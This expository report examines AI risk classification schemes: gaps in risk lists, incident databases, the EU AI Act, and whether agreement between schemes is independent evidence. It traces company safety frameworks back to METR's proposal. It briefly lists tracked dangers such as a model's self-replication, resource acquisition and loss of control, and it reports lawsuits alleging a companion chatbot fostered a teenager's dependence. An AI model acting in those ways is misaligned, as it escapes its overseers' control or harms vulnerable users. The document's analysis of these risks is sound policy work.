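*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risk frameworks published by researchers and adds new ones as they appear. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental harm. The average framework covers eight subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from AI systems interacting with one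 another, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

Frameworks have not become broader as they have multiplied. In 2024, when the repository contained 43 of them, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that the average framework already mentioned about eight of 23 subdomains (34%). Some of this narrowness is harmless, because a framework for language models has no reason to cover everything. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so it cannot show whether a framework has left out something serious.

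A list may also appear to omit a risk because it sorts risks differently. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, note that China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose version 2.0 appeared in September 2025, sorts risks by their source rather than by the kind of harm. A CV ranker that marks down women could appear there as a fault in the model or its training data, and in another list as discrimination, so comparing only the headings would wrongly suggest that one list leaves the risk out.

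### Estimating what two lists both missed

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many harms two lists have both missed. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose one team lists 40 harms from AI and another team lists 30, and 24 harms are on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30 harms, which is 80%. If it found 80% of all harms, its 40 imply a total of 50:

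total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different harms, so about four of the estimated 50 appear on neither list. The method estimates how many harms are missing but cannot identify them.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that a harm on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose instead that the second team copied 20 harms from the first list and found ten by itself. The copied harms are on both lists automatically, so they are no evidence of how thorough the first team was. Four of the ten harms that the second team found were also on the first list, which suggests that the first team had found 40% of the harms that weren't copied. It had listed 20 of these, so there were about 50, or 70 including the copied ones. The two lists together still contain 46 harms,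 so both teams missed about 24.

The estimate can be too low even if no team copies another. Two teams that follow the same news will both list biased hiring software and both miss risks that journalists ignore, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would. If AI schemes borrow from one another, that also increases their overlap and is likely to make the estimate too low.

The method can also overestimate. A list of hacking dangers and a list of harms to job applicants may have nothing in common, and the formula would then divide by zero. The result also depends on how finely the teams divide harms. *AIR 2024* has 60 types of discrimination and bias, which another list might count as one. The estimate excludes harms that neither team could have discovered because nobody knows about them yet.

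### EU risk classes and recorded harm

A more direct test is to classify the systems behind harms that have already happened. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, mostly from news reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to assign each incident to a class under the EU Act. An earlier version put 3% of incidents in the banned class and 35% in the high-risk class. The latest figures are 5% and 26%. In both versions, more than six in ten incidents involved systems outside the top two classes.

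Many of these incidents involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. Systems that generate such material now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and most of the recent incidents involving malicious actors are frauds, scams or targeted attacks. The EU Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but a fraudster imitating a relative's voice will ignore the disclosure duty.

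The shares do not prove that the EU chose its list badly, because we also need to know how common high-risk systems are. The appliedAI study of 106 business applications rated 18% of them high-risk and 40% unclear. If only the 18% were in the top two classes, each of those applications would account for about twice as many incidents as each of the others:

(31 ÷ 18) ÷ (69 ÷ 82) ≈ 2.0

If the unclear applications were high-risk as well, the ratio would fall to about a third:

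(31 ÷ 58) ÷ (69 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.3

The same incident records could therefore be evidence for or against the EU's list. The appliedAI sample is also a poor match for the incidents, because it covers business software, while many deepfakes come from consumer apps. The shares also don't account for severity, so a crude fake advertisement counts as much as a death.

The class labels are uncertain too. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the MIT classifier as a proof of concept. Its developers now report that it agrees with expert consensus about as often as two human experts agree with each other. Language models did less well in *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a separate project in which experts labeled 2,285 incidents and models tried to reproduce the labels. The best model matched the experts' EU risk class in 54% of test cases, and their label for whether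 the harm arose before or after deployment in more than 90%.

### Who gets into the records

Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to the database. The size of a collection also depends on how researchers build it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor the OECD runs on news reports. The monitor sometimes splits one event into several entries, but the paper treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues searched hundreds of millions of news articles, many of them Chinese, and identified 54,386 incidents.

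*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also names reporting bias as a main limitation of this evidence. The bias probably makes the EU's high-risk list look worse than it is. Politicians and reporters find out about fake videos of politicians, but an applicant rejected by a CV ranker usually cannot tell that software was involved. A database built from news reports will therefore miss most harm from hiring and credit tools.

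Slow harms, such as AI gradually lowering pay in a profession, are even less likely to appear, because they don't happen on a particular day that a journalist can report. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, its tracker never shows more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year.

This affects any comparison between predicted and recorded harm. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers describe in the documents accompanying their models, the risks that researchers list, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database:

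| Kind of risk | Developers' documents | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both underrate malicious use. But they defend the researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm, arguing that such harm takes longer to appear and is harder to trace. This is reasonable, but it means that the records are better evidence of what a list neglects than of what it overrates. A harm that is common in the records and rare on a list is good evidence of a gap in the list, but one that is rare in the records may just be hard to see.

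### Recalled medical devices

Medical device makers have to report many failures to regulators, so records of device failures depend less on journalists. In 2025, Lee, Kramer and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* on 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

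Nearly all AI devices on the US market are in class II, the FDA's middle class, so few if any of the recalled ones were in another class. The EU AI Act would classify most of them as high-risk, so its high-risk class covers these failures much better than it covers deepfakes. But that class would also include most of the 890 devices that were not recalled, so it does little to distinguish the devices that failed.

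Medical device recall statistics include only products that regulators treat as medical devices. If a general chatbot gives dangerous advice about chest pain, it won't appear in them, however often this happens. Regulators therefore can't use recalls to find products that the device rules should cover but don't.

### Companion chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that the app had drawn him into a dependent relationship with a character and had too few safeguards for children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the app was to blame. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in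 California brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility.

The EU Act would not class either product as high-risk for offering companionship, which is not in any of Annex III's eight areas. The provider's main duty would be to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but a teenager can know this and still become dependent. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's age-related vulnerabilities, if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An authority might apply this ban to an app designed to keep children talking. A companion chatbot could therefore be either banned or subject only to a duty to disclose that it is AI.

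Adding companion chatbots to the high-risk list would be hard. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission would have to show that a new use is at least as risky as the uses already on the list. The Commission can also add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding companionship would probably require new legislation.

A careful comparison of the schemes could have revealed a gap in government texts. *AIR 2024* gives the promotion of self-harm as an example of a risk that company policies mention and government texts tend to miss. The MIT repository also has a subdomain that covers emotional dependence on AI. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly to take a break.

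Court cases are as selective as news reports. A family has to discover the conversations and find a lawyer, and a settlement can keep the evidence out of public view. A few lawsuits can show that the EU's high-risk list omits an alleged cause of serious harm, but they can't show how common that harm is among the millions of people who use chatbots for company.

### One screening model, many employers

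Some harms arise only when many organisations use the same system. Suppose a group of qualified people all apply to the same five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers use different models with independent errors, all five will reject about 0.03% of the applicants. If they share one model, all five will reject the same 20%.

| | Wrong rejections by each employer | People all five employers reject |
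|---|---|---|
| Five independent models, 20% error | 20,000 | 32 |
| One shared model, 20% error | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One shared model, 10% error | 10,000 | 10,000 |

An auditor who tested the 20% models at a single employer would get the same result in the first two rows. Bias tests would not reveal the difference either if the errors were spread evenly between men and women. The harm to the 20,000 people depends on what other employers use. No employer can see that, and it is not part of any system's class.

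The third row is a harder case because the shared model makes half as many mistakes as the five independent models, yet shuts out over 300 times as many people. Its defenders can point out that the average applicant does better, while its critics can point to the 10,000 people who have nowhere left to apply. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of firms' hiring decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

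Real employers fall between these extremes, since they use different criteria and hold interviews. But using different suppliers may not make errors independent. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems that classify images, speech and text, and found that all the available systems failed on the same cases more often than independent errors would explain.

A California court is considering a case that raises this problem. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment software of one company, Workday, and got none of them. In May 2025 a judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

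A scheme could count this harm if it classified suppliers by how many organisations depend on them. The EU already does this for cloud computing and other IT services in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors designate suppliers as critical based partly on how many financial firms rely on them and how easily those firms could switch. The AI Act has a similar provision for general-purpose models. The Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

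The AI Act does not provide the necessary data on CV rankers. Providers must register high-risk systems in the EU database, but private employers do not have to register their use of them. An authority could ask Workday or its competitors for customer numbers, but it would also need to know how much weight each employer gives the score and how many people apply to several of these employers.

### Harms left to other laws

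A scheme may omit a harm on purpose because another law deals with it. The EU Act leaves data protection, consumer and product liability law in force, and fraud law still applies to fraud committed with a deepfake. Covering more harms can also make a scheme worse. *AIR 2024* points out that some categories in Chinese companies' policies, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

US securities law is a deliberately narrow scheme. Listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and harm to other people matters only if it could cost the company money. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked how much AI harm such disclosures cover by matching 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. In half the cases, neither filing mentioned that type of risk.

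Company filings covered the risk type in 67% of incidents where a system failed or was attacked, but in only 2% of incidents involving harms to society such as disinformation, damage to the supply of news and concentration of power. In one of the missed cases, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies have disclosed many more AI risks since ChatGPT's release, and the share of incidents they missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But they still missed 96% of incidents involving harms to society since 2024.

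Allmendinger and colleagues suggest the difference depends on who can make a company pay. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, while disinformation harms the public at large and seldom gives anyone a claim. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the missing harms cost the companies nothing or the companies failed to disclose a real cost. Language models did most of the coding, though they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample.

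It is reasonable for a narrow scheme to leave a harm to another law only if someone can use that law. Victims of deepfake fraud can go to the police, even if the police rarely catch the fraudster. The families in the chatbot cases could sue, though only after a child had died. This defence of narrow schemes is weakest for a screening model that many employers share. If the model rejects an applicant everywhere because of an unusual career path, discrimination law usually won't help, since an unusual career is not a protected characteristic.

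## When agreement between schemes counts as evidence

If three risk classification schemes all put the same AI system in their top class, most people would be more confident that the system is dangerous than if only one had. This is reasonable up to a point, because several fallible schemes are unlikely to make the same mistake unless something causes them to err together.

### From juries to robustness

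The French mathematician Condorcet stated the idea precisely in his 1785 jury theorem, which applies when a group votes between two answers, one of them correct. If every member is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three jurors who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). With 101 jurors who are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

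The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) accepts that larger groups can be more reliable but rejects the claim that a large enough group is almost certain to be right, because real jurors hear the same witnesses, who can mislead them all.

Scientists make a similar argument when several methods give the same result. Biologists' models all contain false simplifications, so Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. A result they all share probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In his example, three different models all predicted that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions.

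The philosopher William Wimsatt generalised this as robustness. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he compares an argument in which every step must hold with several separate arguments for the same conclusion. If an argument has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, at least one step is wrong about 40% of the time. But three independent arguments of that quality all fail only about 6% of the time (0.4³).

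Wimsatt gives much of the credit for the idea to the psychologist Donald Campbell. In 1959 Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two requirements for showing that a psychological test measures what it is supposed to measure. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait should agree. A questionnaire about shyness, for example, should roughly match what a person's friends report. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits should not agree too closely. If the questionnaire gives the same people high scores for shyness, honesty and ambition, it may only be measuring how they fill in questionnaires. The second requirement matters for risk schemes too, since two schemes that put every system in the top class would always agree.

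### Independence, given the truth

Two schemes A and B are independent if both of these equations hold:

P(A and B both flag it | risky) = P(A flags it | risky) × P(B flags it | risky)

P(A and B both flag it | safe) = P(A flags it | safe) × P(B flags it | safe)

The bar means "given that the system is". With three or more schemes, the probabilities must multiply for all of them together as well as for each pair. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) use the same two equations to define independent evidence for a hypothesis, and also require each piece to support the hypothesis by itself.

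Independent schemes still agree more often than chance, because each is more likely to flag risky systems than safe ones. Suppose 30% of systems are risky, and each scheme flags 80% of the risky ones and 20% of the safe ones. Scheme B then flags 38% of all systems but 58% of those that scheme A flags, even though neither copies the other. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source. If the schemes are independent, B should flag about 20% of the safe systems that A wrongly flags. If it flags 70%, the two have some error in common. But this check requires knowing which systems are safe.

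Schemes can have different authors, wording and legal force without being independent. If a binding law and a voluntary guideline both took their lists of dangers from one report, they will repeat that report's errors. Contact between authors is also a poor guide to independence. *Independence Revisited*, a chapter on Condorcet's theorem, points out that a lack of interaction between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. Two officials who have never met may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook, while two who meet every week may make unrelated mistakes.

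Wimsatt describes a case in which many researchers made the same mistake. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can select among groups as well as individuals. Some of these biologists liked the idea and others doubted it, but almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection had strong effects. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them. Wimsatt attributes the mistake to the modellers' shared habits of simplification, which could produce it without anyone copying anyone else's conclusion.

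Using different instruments does not guarantee independence either. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw an unknown structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, with both light and electron microscopes and after several kinds of preparation. Most scientists now think preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon trace the false agreement to a preparation technique the methods shared.

In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues used six kinds of test to argue that DNA is the substance that passes on inherited traits in bacteria. Critics replied that all six tests depended on the same purified sample, which might have contained traces of protein. The criticism was fair, but the conclusion was right. Finding that results share a source removes the extra support their agreement seemed to give, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

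### Three flags, worked three ways

With the same figures, 300 of 1,000 systems would be risky and 700 safe. If all three schemes flag a system, how likely is it to be risky?

| How the schemes are related | Risky systems that all three flag | Safe systems that all three flag | Probability that a flagged system is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 300 × 0.8³ ≈ 154 | 700 × 0.2³ ≈ 6 | About 96% |
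| All copied one source | 300 × 0.8 = 240 | 700 × 0.2 = 140 | About 63% |
| Even chance of either | About 197 | About 73 | About 73% |

If all three schemes copied one source, their three flags are no stronger evidence than one. Each flag is four times as likely for a risky system as for a safe one, so one flag multiplies the odds that the system is risky by 4, and three independent flags multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

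The third row is closer to 63% than to 96% because unanimity is evidence of copying. All three schemes flag the same 380 of the 1,000 systems if they are copied, but only about 159 if they are independent. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of copying should therefore raise that to about 70% after seeing three flags.

For the same reason, agreement among more schemes can be weaker evidence. If there is an even chance of copying and ten schemes all flag the system, the probability that it is risky is about 66%, lower than if three schemes all flag it. Ten independent schemes with these error rates would all flag a risky system only about 11% of the time, so unanimity among ten mostly suggests a common source. With three schemes, even a 10% chance of copying lowers the probability that the system is risky from 96% to just under 90%.

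These error rates are invented, but the comparison between the rows also applies to real schemes. Real schemes may copy in part, which would put the answer somewhere between the extremes. A reader who doesn't know whether schemes are independent should not treat the classes assigned by three schemes as three pieces of evidence.

### Schemes that share a false assumption

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked the idea that agreement between models supports a conclusion. According to Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, they argued that if we know at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if all the models are false, or we don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result. Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins's models cannot be independent,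 because he requires them to share a biological assumption.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that most models are partly true and partly false. Call the models' shared core C and their varying simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on. If a result follows from C together with each V, and the Vs cover every reasonable possibility, then it follows from C alone. Observation is still needed to determine whether C is true.

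In a similar defence, Weisberg argues that the models jointly support a conditional statement, that if the core holds and nothing else interferes, the result holds too. One example is the Volterra principle, that a pesticide which kills both predators and their prey will increase the prey relative to the predators. Weisberg finds that the principle still holds after adding a limit on prey numbers, and again after allowing for predators becoming full, although both changes alter much of the models' other behaviour.

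Levins and Weisberg defend comparing models to find results that don't depend on any one model's assumptions, but they concede that agreement can't replace observation. The US exemption for decision-support software and the medical device regulators' matrix both go easier on software whose mistakes a doctor is supposed to catch. Their agreement shows that the lighter treatment doesn't depend on whether regulators use a list of conditions or a table. Finding out whether doctors catch the mistakes requires watching them work, as in the mammography experiment, where many did not.

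Margherita Harris raises a related objection in *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021). She agrees that if several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all wrong in the same way. But the scales agree because the person's weight causes each reading, and no such process connects a mathematical model with the truth of its conclusion.

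Some risk schemes classify an AI system by how it performs, and others by what it is used for. A more capable model should score higher on a test of hacking ability, but a CV ranker's real error rate has no effect on its class under the EU's list of high-risk uses. Two laws that both list recruitment will agree about every new CV ranker on the market. Each match repeats the same agreement between legislators, so a thousand matches would be no more evidence than one.

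### Agreement caused by shared facts

Some common causes do not contaminate agreement between schemes. Two schemes may both put stroke software in a high class because a missed stroke can kill, and their agreement is then a sign that both are working. The definition of independence allows for this because it compares schemes only after holding the facts constant.

A shared belief is also harmless if it is beyond serious doubt. Stegenga and Menon give the example of two instruments that both rely on the theory of light waves. Physicists have confirmed the theory so thoroughly that there is a negligible chance of it making both instruments wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when it depends on a shared assumption that could well be false.

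Agreement is harder to interpret when judges share evidence, since they see the facts only through it. Dietrich and List model jurors who all see the same evidence, and whose votes are therefore independent given the evidence but not given the defendant's guilt or innocence. In such models, adding jurors corrects for individual mistakes but not for flaws in the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group performs, loosely speaking, only as well as the facts available to it allow.

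Suppose a provider's technical file misdescribes its system one time in ten. Three careful assessors who rely on that file will be wrong together about one time in ten, and so will 3,000 assessors who rely on it. A single assessor who tests the system may add more evidence than all of them, because the test can go wrong for different reasons.

### When varied evidence confirms less

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that when we don't know whether our sources are reliable, consulting a second independent source is not always better than asking the first one again.

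A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise, each time it tests a system, it has a 20% chance of flagging it at random. As before, 30% of systems are risky. If one source flags a system in two separate tests, the probability that the system is risky is about 76%. If two different sources flag it once each, the probability is about 68%. A source that guessed would seldom flag a system twice, so the repetition is evidence that this source is reliable.

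Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources often have a fixed bias and don't guess at random. If an unreliable source gives the same answer every time, the comparison reverses:

| An unreliable source | One source flags the system twice | Two independent sources flag it once each |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 76% | 68% |
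| Always repeats its answer | 49% | 68% |

Claveau's version fits risk schemes much better. If the EU's list wrongly includes or omits some kind of software, the error will still be there when we consult the list again, so we learn nothing about whether it is right. Variety among schemes therefore usually helps. But Claveau also found that more independence is not always better once sources can be partly independent, and Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that varied evidence can confirm less no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) uses a more realistic model, in which even good instruments sometimes err, and still finds cases where variety fails to help, though fewer of them.

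Two pieces of evidence that each support a claim can even count against it when combined. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, California. Of these, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, while each feature is found in 40% of the other suspects. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Either clue alone raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues lower it to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but it shows why it is not enough for each source to be informative and use a different method.

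Strict independence is also rare in good science. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives the example of the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out a peculiarity of the first species, and then powdered minerals, which ruled out the idea that the particles moved because they came from living things. These experiments had much in common and could have misled Brown in the same way. Schupbach therefore attributes their value to the rival explanations they excluded.

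One way to judge a second scheme is to ask whether it would have exposed a specific mistake the first might have made. If the worry is that a list of high-risk uses is out of date, another list from the same year is little help. Records of people harmed by newer products would be much more useful.

### Agreement on facts and agreement on values

The worked example treats "risky" as a fact that a scheme can get right or wrong, but a risk class depends both on facts about how likely and severe a harm is and on a value judgment about how much of it is acceptable. To count a scheme's mistakes, someone must first set a standard, for example that a hiring tool is risky if it wrongly rejects more than one in ten qualified applicants.

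Different cut-offs can hide a disagreement about the facts. If one regulator puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 15% and imposes strict duties above 10%, and another puts it at 60% and imposes them above 50%, both will classify the system as high-risk. Someone who saw only the classes would think each rating confirmed the other. Where schemes publish their estimates, comparing those gives better evidence than comparing the classes.

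Agreement on the value part instead gives a limit a kind of legitimacy. If many countries, after public debate, accept the same limit on unequal shortlisting, companies and applicants have a reason to respect it, because they can see that it is not one employer's private choice and they know what to expect. This legitimacy depends on who took part and how. A limit that elected legislatures adopted has a stronger claim to it than the same limit agreed among the companies that sell the software.

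Such agreement isn't evidence of fact, however. If a hundred employers all accept a ranker that shortlists women at 80% of the rate for men, that may show what the industry tolerates, but not that the ranker chooses good candidates or that the women it rejects suffer little harm. The jury theorems don't support those conclusions either, because they assume that one answer is correct by a standard outside the vote.

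Some philosophers would object that there are facts about values too, so a consensus on acceptable risk could be evidence of what is truly acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems can apply to moral questions if a correct answer exists before the group decides, even if that answer is a product of society. But the voters would still need to be right more often than wrong and to err independently. We can sometimes check this for factual forecasts by comparing them with what later happens. We have no comparable record for judgements about acceptable risk, and legislators in neighbouring countries who grew up with similar moral views are unlikely to err independently.

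### When one dissent outweighs many agreements

Suppose a fourth scheme, independent of the others and equally accurate, does not flag the system that the first three flagged. If all four are independent, the system is still about 87% likely to be risky. But if the first three copied one source, the fourth scheme's disagreement cancels their flags completely, however many copies there are, and the probability returns to the initial 30%.

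A dissent can be even stronger evidence if the dissenter had reason to agree. Suppose a company is reluctant to put its own models in the top class, and flags 40% of the risky ones and only 2% of the safe ones. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the company misses most risky models, but a flag is strong evidence of risk, because it is 20 times as likely for a risky model as for a safe one. Now suppose the company flags one of its models and three outside schemes do not. If all three were copied from one source, with the same 80% and 20% rates as before, the model is about 68% likely to be risky, even though the schemes are three to one against flagging it.

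OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" class looks like an alarm of this kind, since the class brings costly safeguards. How strong this evidence is depends on how often OpenAI would put a safer model in the same class. OpenAI chooses the higher class when in doubt, which makes false alarms more likely, and a wish to advertise a powerful product might do so too. If the company flagged 20% of safe models, its alarm would only double the odds that a model is dangerous, which is weaker evidence than a flag from one of the ordinary schemes.

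Many dissents deserve much less attention. Two people who apply the same scheme often assign different classes, so a lone dissent may be one assessor's mistake. When a scheme does not cover a system, the lack of a class is not a dissent. A dissenter who agrees on the likely harm but tolerates more of it has different values, which is no reason to revise the estimate of harm.

Wimsatt's procedure for checking robustness includes explaining any failure of agreement, and Wade's flour beetle experiment shows why. This one experiment contradicted almost all of twelve models, but it did not rely on their assumptions, and other biologists could repeat it. The conflict also led Wade to re-examine the models for what they had in common, which further agreement between them would not have prompted him to do.

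## How much the schemes share

Three schemes copied from one source are little better as evidence than one scheme, so it matters where the ideas in today's schemes came from. Many schemes name their sources in footnotes and acknowledgements. Where they don't, readers can sometimes identify the sources from the wording.

### One definition and two projects

The OECD adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019, and many later laws start from it. In the wording that Aiken quotes, an AI system is a machine-based system that can influence its environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. The US Congress used similar words in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST's framework cites the OECD as one of two sources for its definition. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition so that a system "infers" from its input how to generate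 outputs, and its objectives may be "explicit or implicit". EU legislators, who were then finishing the AI Act, adopted both phrases, as did Colorado's legislature in 2024 and California's in SB 53.

A common definition mostly helps, because people in different countries can be sure they mean the same kind of software. But it also means several laws can leave out the same systems. A lender's scorecard whose points a manager set by hand probably infers nothing, so it may fall outside both the EU Act and Colorado's 2024 text. Because the two share a definition, Colorado's omission wouldn't be evidence that the EU's was right. US fair-lending law still applies to the scorecard, since that law doesn't depend on a definition of AI.

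The frameworks in the Georgetown experiment also have common origins. Frameworks A, B and C came from talks with the US Department of Homeland Security, and Framework D came from an OECD working group. Aiken reports that the two sets of talks took place independently but "did inform one another". Homeland Security officials joined the OECD group, whose framework adopted dimensions from the American talks. Aiken reasonably uses this to show that demand for classification goes beyond one agency or country. But because some of the same people took part in both sets of talks, it doesn't show that the two groups separately chose autonomy and impact as dimensions. A scheme that borrows a dimension also takes on its weaknesses, and respondents struggled to rate autonomy under every framework.

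OECD (2022) presents the finished framework, which has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The OECD offers it as a baseline for other work, including registers of AI systems, industry-specific frameworks and common incident reports. It describes systems without ranking them, so a regulator can adopt its vocabulary without accepting anyone else's judgments about particular systems.

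### From one proposal to twelve company frameworks

The AI companies' safety frameworks draw on fewer sources. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that each company write a "responsible scaling policy" stating which model abilities it could handle with its current protections and when it would have to stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave such a policy five components: limits on dangerous abilities, protections, evaluation, a planned response if a model passes the limits, and accountability. Its two example dangers were help with biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term for a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles.

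METR seems to have influenced Anthropic, although Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic (2023) credits ARC Evals with originating the broader framework, "which inspired our approach", and *Scaling AI Safely*, a review by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, notes that ARC Evals helped to write the policy. Anthropic also modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

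OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, acknowledges responsible scaling policies, links to METR's proposal, and encourages other companies to adopt something similar. The Federation of American Scientists describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to METR's outline under a different name. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government paper in its first footnote, and thanks METR for its expertise.

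Later that month 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Three of the signatories already had such frameworks, so the summit spread an existing format. METR's first comparison of the frameworks, in August 2024, covered only those three. By December 2025 there were twelve to compare, ten of them from the original signatories.

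METR's summaries of the dangers in each framework give these counts:

| Danger | Frameworks that cover it, of 12 | Must providers always assess it under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 | Yes |
| Automated AI research | 6 | As part of loss of control |
| Loss of control, self-replication or misalignment | 4 | Yes |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | Yes |
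| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | No |

The agreement of eleven out of twelve companies on the first two rows is closer to one well-informed opinion that eleven companies found acceptable than to eleven independent ones. Most of these companies wrote their frameworks after reading the first three or after promising in Seoul to produce one, and the first three all acknowledge METR. The shared opinion may still be correct. METR had reasons for its concern about biological weapons, and cited biologists who had argued that language models could remove some of the obstacles that past weapons programmes met.

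The lower rows are more revealing because companies made different choices there. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but its 2025 version does not. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025, so at least one of the two companies must have been following its own judgement. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks include unlawful discrimination and focus more than the others on risks in particular industries. METR cautions that some of the policies differ substantially despite their common parts.

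Companies also reuse their own earlier criteria. In 2023 OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them. Its 2025 framework, which it used to classify GPT-6 Astra, still includes one of the 2023 conditions for "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model meets that condition if it can carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

### From company practice into law

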